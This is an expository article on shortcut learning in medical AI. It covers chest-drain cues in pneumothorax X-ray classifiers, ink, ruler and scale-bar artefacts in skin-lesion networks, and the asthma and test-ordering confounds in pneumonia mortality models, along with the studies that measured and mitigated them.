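The external test in the NIH column would have been little help on its own. Without drain labels, the researchers would have seen the AUC fall from 0.81 to 0.74 at the new hospital and might have blamed different scanners or patients. They could find the score of 0.66 on untreated patients only by evaluating those patients separately. Drains accompany pneumothorax at any hospital that treats the condition, so they remain predictive in an external test, unlike a marker specific to one hospital.

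### The drain or the size of the collapse

Perhaps doctors put drains into patients with large collapses, which are easier to see. Rueckel and colleagues could check this because their 3,062 Munich X-rays, all of patients lying on their backs, had labels for both tubes and the size of each pneumothorax. In every size group, about three quarters of the patients with one collapsed lung had a tube, so size can't explain much of the difference among these patients. Tubes strongly affected three of the four algorithms they tested, whatever the size of the collapse.

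The study's most telling test reversed the usual pattern, comparing ill patients without chest tubes to healthy patients with them. One of the company prototypes, trained on the NIH images, could not tell the two groups apart at all. When the ill patients had tubes and the healthy ones did not, its AUC was 0.856. This is much better evidence of a shortcut than a difference in performance between two subsets of patients, because a network that ignored tubes would not be expected to fail when the pattern was reversed.

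Tubes were present in 74.9% of the patients with one collapsed lung and 12.7% of those with none. A rule based only on the presence of a tube would therefore have an AUC of (0.749 + 0.873)/2 = 0.81. The established algorithms, trained only on public data without outlines of the collapse, had AUCs of at most 0.778 on these X-rays.

### Labelling the drains by hand

These checks all require drain labels, and radiologists' time is expensive. In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023) tried labelling without radiologists. Two of the researchers, who had no medical training, studied guides to tubes on X-rays and then independently labelled 3,709 NIH images of pneumothorax for drains. They kept the 3,543 images on which both were certain. They also labelled four types of tube in 1,011 images from the Spanish collection PadChest,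 and released everything as a dataset called NEATX.

A network trained on the NIH part detected drains with an AUC of about 0.92 when tested against the non-experts' labels, and 0.93 and 0.90 against two sets of labels from a radiologist. The researchers found moderate agreement at best between the NIH disease labels and three sets of labels from experts who had looked at the images, so spotting a tube seems easier than diagnosing a disease. They still advised against using non-expert labels to claim that one algorithm is better than another.

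NEATX's NIH labels cover only patients with a pneumothorax. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a drain detector on NEATX and ran it on the remaining test images. They tested six networks pretrained to match X-rays with text. Five detected pneumothorax better in images with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure of precision and recall adjusted for how common the disease is. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, is weak evidence against this pattern because it had done no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax on another dataset.

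Pedersen and colleagues used the same drain labels to look for a drain shortcut in MedCLIP, one of those six networks. They trained their small classifiers on 69,625 NIH images and tested them on 25,596 others. The final classifier's AUC was 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for images without, a much smaller gap than in the earlier studies. But each group contained both ill and healthy patients, all with the same drain status, so the drain couldn't help separate the ill from the healthy. One would therefore expect a small gap even from a model that relies heavily on drains.

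The other evidence from Pedersen and colleagues is weak too. Among healthy patients, the classifiers at late layers were more confident about images with drains. They took this as a sign of a localised shortcut, but they measured confidence as distance from a probability of 0.5, which doesn't show whether the drain pushed the answer towards ill or healthy. They found no notable difference in AUC between men and women on the NIH images. In PadChest, enlarged hearts were about equally common on both makes of scanner, and their confidence curves showed no sign of a scanner shortcut, unlike those for pneumothorax.

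The automatic labels are doubtful. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images by eye and found drains in three that the detector had marked as drain-free. The detector may also often report drains that are not there. According to the labels, 46% of the NIH test patients without a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 12.7% among the bedridden patients in Munich. A detector trained only on images of collapsed lungs may not work well on images of other chests.

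### Teaching a network where to look

Rueckel and colleagues tried to weaken the shortcut by outlining the collapse on the training images. Every positive training image for their final algorithm had an outline, and the network had to locate the pneumothorax as well as report it. Its AUC was 0.892 for patients with tubes and 0.831 for those without. The intermediate version, which had outlines for 47% of its positive images, had AUCs of 0.767 and 0.601. The final version also trained on images from more hospitals, including a small share from the Munich hospital, so the outlines may not explain all of the improvement. Outlining could work even against cues nobody has identified, since the annotator only needs to mark the disease.

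A simpler remedy is to leave out the images with drains. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* reports AUCs above 0.94 for systems developed without them.

Developers can also train a model to recognise drains as well as pneumothorax. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested Annalise CXR, a commercial product trained to recognise 124 findings, including drains. For ordinary pneumothorax, its AUC was 0.981 on all patients and 0.986 on those without a drain. The company funded the study and employed most of the researchers, the test patients came from the same population as the training data, and only 65 of the drain-free patients had an ordinary pneumothorax. Even so, the result shows that a model doesn't have to perform worse on patients without a drain.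 The researchers thought the labels had helped, noting that the largest drop came in patients who weren't upright, the only subgroup they tested that had no label in training. As they acknowledged, a pneumothorax is also harder to see when a patient is lying down.

### Recalibrating for the drain

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, correct the network's scores without changing the network itself. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the patients it scores at 0.7 are ill. Suppose half the patients in a training set are ill, and 75% of the ill but only 25% of the healthy have a drain. Then 75% of the patients with drains are ill, compared with 25% of those without. A model calibrated in each group has to start from these different rates, so it gives the same lung a higher score when there is a drain beside it.

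The correction moves both groups to one common rate. For a group in which a share π of patients is ill, and a common rate π\*, the formula is:

new odds = old odds × [π\*/(1 − π\*)] ÷ [π/(1 − π)]

With a common rate of 50%, this divides the odds by three for patients with drains and multiplies them by three for those without. A score of 0.40 for an image without a drain rises to 0.67, and a score of 0.60 for an image with a drain falls to 0.33. In practice, Kina and Petersen fitted a separate correction for each group on validation data, weighted so that ill and healthy patients counted equally.

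One study trained networks on CheXpert images in which chest drains were correlated with illness, then tested them on two groups of cases. In the group that fit this shortcut, ill patients had drains and healthy patients didn't. In the group that contradicted it, healthy patients had drains and ill patients didn't.

| Network | Fit, before | Contradict, before | Fit, after | Contradict, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
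| DenseNet-121, fully trained | 0.995 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, pretrained and frozen | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight, pretrained and frozen | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

Before the correction, DenseNet ranked most of the pairs that contradict the shortcut the wrong way round. Afterwards it did equally well on pairs that contradict the shortcut and pairs that fit it, so it must have learned something about the disease as well as about drains. The two pretrained networks ended up doing better on the contradicting pairs, which suggests that the correction overshot and made them treat a drain as evidence against a pneumothorax.

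The test set had only 100 images, 25 for each combination of disease and drain. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.73 from 25 ill and 25 healthy patients has a margin of error of about 0.14. Most of the drain labels came from another classifier, which had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 images, although the researchers kept only its most confident labels.

The method also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. This is easy if the tool is used only on untreated patients, but then every patient gets the same correction, so their ranking stays essentially the same. The number who exceed a fixed threshold does change. Recalibration can therefore correct a threshold that is too high for untreated patients, but it can't make the tool better at telling which of them are ill.

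### Who notices the drain

A chest drain is a real consequence of the disease, unlike a hospital's marker or a line of text in the corner of the image. A network that reports a pneumothorax whenever it detects a drain is often right, so the shortcut is easy to mistake for skill. *A national evaluation of intercostal chest drain removal strategies* (2025) describes wide disagreement over when to remove drains, so the shortcut's reliability can also vary between hospitals.

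The NIH labels would not have alerted a developer to the chest drains. Oakden-Rayner recognised the tubes among the network's errors and knew they meant the patients had already been treated. The researchers also found that automatic clustering could partly separate images with drains from the rest, but someone still had to look at the clusters and work out how they differed.

Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) also started from clinical knowledge. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, they had an AI coding agent build a pneumothorax detector, and a clinician told the agent that drains might be a shortcut. The agent then trained a drain detector on a small public dataset, used it to label the NIH images, and rebalanced the training data, among other changes. The pneumothorax detector's dependence on drains, measured by partial correlation, fell from 0.53 to 0.07. On drain-free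 images from a hospital in Nagoya, its AUC rose from 0.701 to 0.898.

At its default threshold, the finished model still detected only 68% of pneumothoraces without a drain. According to the agent's user guide, the threshold favours specificity because a missed pneumothorax does more harm than a false alarm, but that is a reason to favour sensitivity instead.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, from November 2026, the researchers also had an AI agent identify the spurious features instead of naming them in advance. They built a training set of 1,152 CheXpert images in which every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and no other patient did. But they had chosen the drain as the shortcut themselves, seven years after a radiologist had noticed it.

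## Ink, rulers and plasters in skin-lesion images

Dermatologists examine moles through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier that can also take photographs. If a mole worries them, they may mark the skin beside it with violet surgical ink or hold a ruler against it. They measure it because a diameter above 6 mm is a warning sign of melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer. The Skin Cancer Foundation's *A Sharper Eye* lists this sign along with asymmetry, an irregular border and uneven colour. Ink and rulers therefore tend to appear in photographs of the more suspicious lesions. Unlike a chest drain, which shows that a doctor has treated the patient, ink shows only that a doctor was worried, so a network that relies on it does not provide an independent second opinion.

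### The same moles with and without ink

Ink is harmless, so researchers can put it beside any mole and measure what changes. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, photographed 130 lesions with and without surgical ink on the skin. Of these, 107 were benign moles and 23 were melanomas. The researchers gave the photographs to a network that already had European approval as a medical device and had learned from more than 120,000 images. They also cropped the images by hand to remove the ink. These are the results, with the published rates turned into counts:

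| Images of the same lesions | Melanomas caught (of 23) | Moles wrongly flagged (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| With the ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

Ink cut the network's specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%, so it flagged at least 41 moles as suspected melanomas that it had cleared without ink. Sensitivity rose from 95.7% to 100%, but this meant detecting just one more melanoma. The share of flagged lesions that were melanomas fell from 56% to 28%.

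The AUC barely reflects this damage because every lesion in the marked set had ink. If ink raised every score by the same amount, the ranking, and so the AUC, would not change, but many more moles would cross the threshold for an alarm.

The network raised fewer false alarms on the cropped images than on the original photographs without ink, so cropping did more than undo the effect of the ink. Cropping also removes other surroundings and makes the lesion fill more of the frame, and either change could have helped.

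Winkler and colleagues suggested that ink appeared mostly beside melanomas in the network's training images. That is plausible, but outside researchers can't check this because the images are proprietary.

The evidence that ink changes the output is much stronger, because each lesion was photographed with and without ink and so serves as its own control. Patients with and without a chest drain could differ in other ways, but here both photographs show the same patient, skin and diagnosis, and differ only in the ink and any small differences in how they were taken. This design also needs few cases to detect a large effect. The 95% confidence intervals for specificity are far apart, at 76% to 90% without ink and 37% to 55% with it. However, the study included only 23 melanomas, too few to estimate sensitivity precisely.

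### Six scale bars

Many dermatoscopes add a printed scale bar to the image, and its design varies by manufacturer. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added six such bars to images of 130 lesions (107 moles and 23 melanomas), so the versions with and without a bar differed in nothing else. They tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial network trained on more than 150,000 images.

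Without a bar, the network wrongly flagged 13 of the 107 benign moles, a specificity of 87.9%. Four of the six bars increased the false alarms to between 60 and all 107, reducing specificity to between 43.9% and 0%. Sensitivity never exceeded 95.7% with any of the bars, so the network still missed at least one melanoma with each.

Only two of the bars significantly lowered the AUC, to 0.848 and 0.520, but four caused many false alarms. A developer who checked only the AUC could have overlooked at least two harmful bars.

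The other two bars caused no significant loss of specificity. Someone who had tested only one of those might have concluded that scale bars were safe. A paired test covers one artefact in one form, and someone has to suspect that artefact to think of adding it to an image.

Winkler and colleagues recommended keeping scale bars out of images meant for the network unless developers take specific countermeasures. *Skin Deep Unlearning*, a later study of such countermeasures, objects that changing every dermatologist's habits is unrealistic and might make dermatologists less accurate.

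### Where the ruler story comes from

Writers on machine learning often tell the story of a skin-cancer network that learned to detect rulers instead of cancer. The earliest account appears to be an article in The Daily Beast, apparently from 2017, in which the Stanford dermatologist Roberto Novoa discussed a network that he and his colleagues had trained on 129,000 images. In their tests, it diagnosed biopsied lesions as well as dermatologists did.

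The claim about rulers comes from a remark Novoa made to the reporter, explaining that dermatologists tended to measure only the lesions that concerned them. According to the article, the network was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the image contained a ruler. The article doesn't give the number of images with rulers or the size of the effect, and it describes no test in which anyone added or removed a ruler.

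Without such a test, the observation doesn't show that the network used rulers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the lesions photographed with a ruler are malignant, compared with 20% of the others. A network that ignored rulers and classified every lesion correctly would still be "more likely" to report cancer when there was a ruler in the image.

The ruler story still has a better source than the tank legend, because it comes from a named member of the team. It may well be true of the Stanford network. The scale-bar study includes the experiment that the story lacks, but on a different network.

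### Hiding the lesion

The X-ray experiments with blanked-out lungs have a counterpart in dermatology. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) hid the lesions in 2,594 images from the ISIC Archive, a large public collection run by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. They first blacked out the lesion but left its outline visible, then covered the outline too with a black box. Finally, they enlarged the box to at least 250 by 250 pixels in a 299 by 299 image, about 70% of the area. They trained and tested new networks on each version.

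The networks reached an AUC of 0.77 with a box covering the lesion and 0.71 with the large box. In comparison, 157 German dermatologists who judged complete images reached 0.67. This comparison is loose because the dermatologists saw a different set of 100 images, but a network shouldn't be able to perform comparably with the lesion covered.

The result shows that the rest of the image contains information about the diagnosis. It doesn't show that a network trained on complete images uses that information, because the networks in the experiment had no lesion to learn from. Not all of the information is spurious, either. *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification* (2021) points out that skin cancer is more likely on sun-damaged or aged skin, which is still visible around the box.

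The box also gives away the size of the lesion, and melanomas are usually larger than benign moles. Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, questioned the rectangular boxes and stressed the importance of a lesion's shape. A follow-up experiment makes it possible to estimate how much the box reveals. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, replaced everything around the lesion with the average of all the training images, so that every image had the same background:

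| What the network saw of the lesion | AUC with the original background | AUC with the same background everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Only its outline | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| A box around it | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| A box over about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.598 |

In the last two rows of the right-hand column, the box should be the only thing that differs between images. The ordinary box's size, shape and position alone give an AUC of 0.67. The large box still gives 0.60, because the researchers let it grow when a lesion didn't fit underneath. Much of the often-quoted 0.77 could therefore come from lesion size, a legitimate sign of melanoma. The original background still raises the AUC from 0.67 to 0.77 with the ordinary box and from 0.60 to 0.71 with the large one.

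Some of that information is also predictive in images from another source. When Bissoto and colleagues trained networks on ISIC and tested them on 872 images from a teaching atlas, the networks scored 0.71 with the ordinary box and 0.72 with the large one. Lesion size and sun-damaged skin would carry over to a new collection, but so would dermatologists' shared habit of marking the lesions that worry them.

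To find the cues, Bissoto and colleagues labelled seven artefacts by hand in both collections: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches stuck to the skin. Networks could recognise these artefacts even when a box hid 90% of the image, but none correlated more than modestly with the diagnosis. The researchers suggested that networks may combine many weak cues into a strong one, but thought it more likely that the important cues are differences in equipment or procedure that people can't see. If so, a paired test of ink or rulers would miss the cues that matter most in this collection, because nobody would know what to add to the image.

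### Cropping and cutting out

Removing the area around the lesion deals with many artefacts at once, including unknown ones. In *The effects of masking in melanoma image classification with CNNs*, Nunnari, Ezema and Sonntag compared several ways of doing this on 7,818 ISIC images. Complete images gave an AUC of 0.948. Blacking out the outer 30% of each image lowered it to 0.937, and blacking out nearly everything except the lesion lowered it to 0.930. Cropping to a rectangle around the lesion raised it to 0.955, perhaps because the lesion filled the network's input and showed more detail. These were internal tests, so the small losses from masking could mean that the networks had lost either useful information about the skin or a shortcut.

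*Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification* also used external tests, with one set of networks trained on ISIC images and another on HAM, a collection with fewer artefacts. On images from a Portuguese hospital, most of which had black corners, the HAM networks had a sensitivity of 95.5% but a specificity of only 30.9%. Cropping out the corners raised specificity to 65.8% and lowered sensitivity to 93.5%.

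The same crop helped the networks trained on ISIC less. Their specificity rose from 85.4% to 89.4%, but their sensitivity fell from 82% to 67.5%, so they missed many more melanomas. Before cropping, the networks may have classified some melanomas correctly only because of the black corners. The researchers also warned that cropping changes the resolution and can cut off part of a lesion. Unlike the digital scale bars, cropping therefore can't isolate the effect of the corners.

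Cutting out the lesion along its outline also had mixed results. For the HAM networks, it raised balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) from 63.2% to 84.4% on the Portuguese images but lowered it from 75.7% to 71.1% on images from two German hospitals.

The cutting can also introduce an artefact. The researchers had used software to draw the outlines. When they replaced these with a dermatologist's outlines of the same Portuguese lesions, the specificity of the ISIC networks fell from 82.4% to 63.2%. The lesions and the networks hadn't changed, so the networks must have been sensitive to how the outlines were drawn.

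### Training a network to ignore ink

Developers can also try to change what the network learns, rather than the images. In a method called Learning Not to Learn, the network uses the same internal numbers to diagnose the lesion and to detect an artefact such as ink. Training improves the artefact detector, but it also adjusts the shared part of the network to make the artefact harder to detect. If this works, the internal numbers no longer contain information about the ink, so the diagnosis can't depend on it.

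In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues applied this method to their seven artefacts together. They tested it on "trap sets" they had built, in which the correlations between artefacts and diagnosis in the training data are reversed in the test data. They saw some promise, but concluded that debiasing methods were not ready to solve the problem for skin lesions.

*Skin Deep Unlearning* had more success with one artefact at a time, and used the paired images from the ink study as a test. The researchers couldn't retrain the commercial network, so they made a biased one of their own. They removed every benign image with ink from the training data and added 20 altered copies of each melanoma with ink. They did much the same for rulers, then added rulers digitally to the plain test images. Besides Learning Not to Learn, they tried Turning a Blind Eye, which trains the shared part until the artefact detector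 can only guess, and a combination of the two. The table gives AUCs on the same 130 lesions:

| Training method | No ink | Ink | No ruler | Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| Turning a Blind Eye | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| Combination | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

Every method reduced the harm without much effect on the plain images, though none removed it completely. The best method for ink was the worst for rulers, so a developer would need paired images of each artefact to choose a method.

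The study reports only AUCs for this test, which is a serious gap. The commercial network had an AUC of 0.922 on marked images and still flagged more than half of the benign moles. An AUC of 0.957 is better, but a clinic can't work out from it how many false alarms would remain at the threshold the clinic uses. The method also requires someone to label the artefact in every training image. The researchers detected ink by colour and checked the results by hand, and they labelled the rulers entirely by hand.

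### Plasters beside benign moles

Some ISIC images, mainly those of benign moles, show coloured plasters on the skin near the lesion. A network that associates plasters with benign moles could miss a melanoma because there is a plaster next to it. Associating ink with melanoma instead causes false alarms, and some patients have a harmless mole removed.

Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, built a training set with this pattern from the archive. It had 1,800 benign and 1,800 malignant images, with plasters in half of the benign ones but only ten of the malignant ones. The researchers chose these proportions, so they don't describe the whole archive. The rule "plaster means benign, no plaster means malignant" is right for 75% of these images. In the test set, plasters were equally common in both classes, and the network did badly on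 melanomas with plasters.

To correct the network, the researchers first calculated which parts of each image raised its score for the predicted class, and grouped these parts into seven regions. They gave the regions to GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that can interpret images, along with a short description of what benign and malignant lesions look like. GPT-4o classified each region as relevant or irrelevant to the diagnosis. The researchers then trained the network further, penalizing it for sensitivity to the irrelevant regions.

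This significantly improved accuracy in the group where the network had done worst, without lowering its average accuracy. Rebalancing the groups also helped the worst group, but considerably lowered overall accuracy. In a parallel experiment on knee X-rays with hospital markers, GPT-4o's verdicts were right 87% of the time and the newer GPT-5's were always right, so this step has become more reliable.

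GPT-4o rejected regions outside the lesion even when they contained no plaster, so the penalty may also reduce reliance on shadows, reflections and other cues that nobody has listed. Bissoto and colleagues' hand-labelling suggests such cues matter. But the penalty also penalises the network for using sun-damaged skin, which is real evidence of risk. It also can't separate the lesion from an artefact that lies across it, such as a hair or a ruler, or from one that affects every pixel, such as a camera's colour balance.

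## Asthma, pneumonia deaths and treatment missing from patient records

Patient records can mislead a model even without an artefact like the ink or chest drains that a doctor can see in an image. In the mid-1990s, a project at the University of Pittsburgh trained models that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. Patients with asthma in the data did die less often, but a hospital that acted on this pattern would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home.

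The project was meant to help doctors decide which patients to admit. Caruana (2017), a member of the team, later said in a talk that the plan was for low-risk patients to go home with antibiotics and call if they didn't feel better, while high-risk patients would go into hospital.

### The records and the models

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 American hospitals. About 11% of them died in hospital. Each record had 46 items, including age, asthma, blood pressure, laboratory results and X-ray findings, but nothing about treatment.

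The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included logistic regression (which adds up weighted inputs), a set of if-then rules, and a neural network with about 600 weights. Because the goal was to find patients who could safely stay at home, the researchers counted deaths among the patients with the lowest predicted risk. For every model, fewer than 1.5% of the patients in the lowest-risk 30% died. The researchers also tried other shares, from 10% to 60%, and at each one the death rates for the different models were within one percentage point of each other.

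Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recalled in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the project's most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. These figures match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used a different group of 2,287 patients and models that predicted death, severe complications or emergency admission to intensive care. On the 14,199 hospital patients, the network's lead was only about 0.02.

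A hospital would lose less by choosing a readable model than even the larger gap suggests. The logistic regression in the 2005 paper scored 0.828 when trained on 1,200 patients but only 0.774 when trained on all 1,601, possibly because of how it selected its inputs. A set of readable rules scored 0.851, close to the network's 0.863.

### How good care became a low risk score

The asthma pattern came to light through rules written by a computer program. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the program, which wrote rules such as "if the patient is under 23 and has a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5, predict low risk". According to Caruana and colleagues, the program also learned that a history of asthma meant a lower risk of death. They explained that doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with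 asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than average.

Some invented numbers show how this could kill people. Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die at home, 12% on an ordinary ward and 6% in intensive care. Doctors know the danger, so they send 90% of these patients to intensive care and the rest to a ward. Their death rate is then 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 12% = 6.6%, compared with, say, 11% for other hospital patients.

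The model is trained to match those death rates, so it learns to give patients with asthma a lower risk. Intensive care explains the difference, but the model can't account for it because it isn't among the inputs. Although the model's predictions match the old records perfectly, a hospital that uses it to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 8% will send home the patients with asthma, and 20% of them will die. That is 134 extra deaths for every 1,000 such patients.

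Adding treatment to the inputs wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody knows a patient's treatment until the doctor decides on it. The 2005 paper makes this point about intensive care and length of stay, which its network learned to predict as extra outputs during training but could not use as inputs.

Intensive care is a step between asthma and survival. It isn't strictly a confounder, because it doesn't influence who has asthma. The association is still spurious, since it fails once the tool changes who gets that care.

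The association is well supported, because Caruana and colleagues found it again when they trained a new model on the same 14,199 patients. The explanation that intensive care lowered the death rate is less certain, because they gave no figures for how many patients with asthma went to intensive care or how those patients fared there. Doctors may also have admitted patients with asthma when their pneumonia was milder, which would lower the death rate among those in hospital even if intensive care made no difference. Under either explanation, the records don't show how these patients would do at home.

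### Why the team turned down the network

The team assumed that if the rules contained the asthma pattern, the network had learned it too. They could have tested this by changing only the asthma entry in a patient's record and checking the network's output, much as DeGrave and colleagues later swapped markers on X-rays. They also knew of possible fixes, such as removing the asthma input or retraining without patients with asthma.

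The team worried about patterns they hadn't thought of. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive care, so a network could learn that pregnancy lowers risk. The team therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients. The logistic regression model had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight from negative to zero or a positive value.

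By 2015, Caruana and colleagues could offer a more accurate readable model. It calculates the log-odds of death, ln[p/(1 − p)], as a sum:

log-odds = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve for one input, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of inputs. The pneumonia model had 46 single-input terms and 10 pairs, and a doctor can look at a graph of each. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, says the model was as accurate as the project's best networks on these data.

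The graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier or more aggressive care was again the reason, but had not confirmed it. The original team hadn't recognised either pattern, although some of its models were readable. Reading a model takes time. The rule sets in the 1997 study contained 90 to 427 rules each, and a second model in the 2015 paper, which predicted hospital readmission, had more than 4,000 terms. An expert is also likely to question only the terms that look wrong, so a misleading pattern that agrees with medical expectations could go unnoticed.

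Repairing a term is harder than spotting it. Setting the asthma term to zero treats asthma as irrelevant, while a positive value has to come from medical judgement because the data can't supply it. If developers delete the asthma input and retrain, the model may learn part of the same pattern from the wheezing input. A repair may also lower the AUC on held-out patients, because the original pattern holds for them too, in which case a developer who relied on AUC alone would keep the dangerous version.

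### Test orders as a signal

The 2015 model also predicted a lower risk for patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function. The database used zero both for normal results and for results missing from the medical record. Caruana and colleagues inferred that doctors tended not to order the test for patients who looked healthy. A model that appears to use blood chemistry can therefore be relying on doctors' judgement of who looks healthy.

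Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured this effect in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they checked whether an order for the test, whatever the result, was associated with being alive about three years later. After adjusting for age, sex and race, they found an association for 233 of the tests. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, which included tests typically ordered at routine check-ups, such as cholesterol, patients who had the test were more likely to survive.

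The timing of a test was often more informative than its result. The table gives three-year survival for patients who had a white blood cell count, which can indicate infection and other illnesses:

| Timing of the count | Normal result | Low result | High result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 am | 85.4% | – | – |
| 4 pm | – | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| Less than a day after the last count | 78.9% | – | – |
| At least a year after the last count | – | 97.4% | 95.3% |

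Patients with a normal result at 4 am did worse than patients with an abnormal result at 4 pm, because doctors rarely order blood tests at night unless they are worried. For 174 tests, the timing or the result improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of these tests (68%).

Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models with one kind of test at a time, so timing might add much less to a model that had a patient's full history. Some of the effect could be biological, since certain blood values vary over the day. The study compared timing with test results but did not measure how accurately either predicts survival.

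More recent datasets contain the same signal. *Predicting Early Functional Decline from Longitudinal Laboratory and Vital Sign Trajectories* (2026) followed 297,861 participants in an American research programme. Results for the blood protein albumin were missing for 32.1% of people who later developed functional impairment and 51.4% of those who did not. Leaving out patients with few results creates a different bias. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) found that severely ill patients had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy ones, so a dataset restricted to well-documented patients contains too many sick people.

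Filling in missing test results doesn't necessarily hide from a model which tests doctors ordered. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* used a separate network to estimate missing results, but the prediction model could still partly access this information. A placeholder value makes the information explicit, as Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) show in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* with the example of lactate, a blood test whose result can't be negative. If analysts enter −1 for every patient without a result, the lactate column records exactly which patients the doctors chose to test.

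### Agreement between hospitals

Zech's pneumonia network lost accuracy at a new hospital because the link between hospital and disease had changed. The asthma rule, however, would pass an external test at any hospital that treats asthmatic pneumonia patients with the same caution. The Pittsburgh data came from 78 hospitals in 23 states, and the models still learned the rule. The link between asthma and lower mortality would break only when a hospital started sending patients home on the model's advice, and no test on past records can reproduce that.

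Shahin and colleagues proved more generally that when doctors decide whom to test, a comparison between hospitals can't establish that the same bodily state leads to the same outcome everywhere, even if the hospitals' results agree. If the results disagree, at least one of the comparison's assumptions is false, but it may not be the assumption of shared biology. In their worked example, outcomes differ between hospitals by 9.6 percentage points even though the biology is identical.

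The proof covers a particular class of models, and the limit may not apply to some kinds of data. If hospitals give every patient a test, its presence in a record no longer reflects a doctor's suspicion. Researchers can then determine whether the biology is the same if further conditions hold, such as the test fully capturing the relevant biology and working identically at every hospital.

### Forecasting deaths and deciding treatment

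The asthma pattern can be harmless, even useful, if a hospital uses the model only to forecast outcomes under its existing care. In the invented example, 6.6% of patients with asthma die, and a hospital planning for next year needs that figure. The company that compiled the 14,199 records did so mainly to compare hospitals' death rates after adjusting for how ill their patients were. "Correcting" the asthma term would distort that comparison, because the model would predict too many deaths among patients with asthma and hospitals that treat many of them would look better than they are. Agniel and colleagues likewise suggest that insurers and researchers could use test timing to estimate patients' general health.

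This defence is sound as long as care doesn't change, but a forecast can change care. A doctor who sees a low risk score may move a patient with asthma out of intensive care, even if nobody intended the score to guide treatment. Hospital policies change too. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), which predicted bloodstream infections at a hospital in Leuven, warns that new testing practices can alter what a missing result means and so make a model less accurate.

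To decide where to treat a patient, a doctor needs to estimate the risk of death both at home and in hospital. Cooper and colleagues had data only on hospital patients in 1997, so they stated the assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption may be false for patients with asthma. Sending patients home at random would test it, but the researchers ruled that out as unethical.

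The 2005 dataset included patients treated at home, but this didn't solve the problem. At one threshold, the network would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, five of whom (1.3%) had a bad outcome. Doctors had sent home 280, five of whom (1.8%) had a bad outcome. The network looks at least as safe as the doctors while admitting fewer people, and the researchers estimated that using it could save about $1.5 billion a year in the United States. But 132 of the 394 had received hospital care, and both the safety comparison and the savings estimate assume that they would have done equally well without it.

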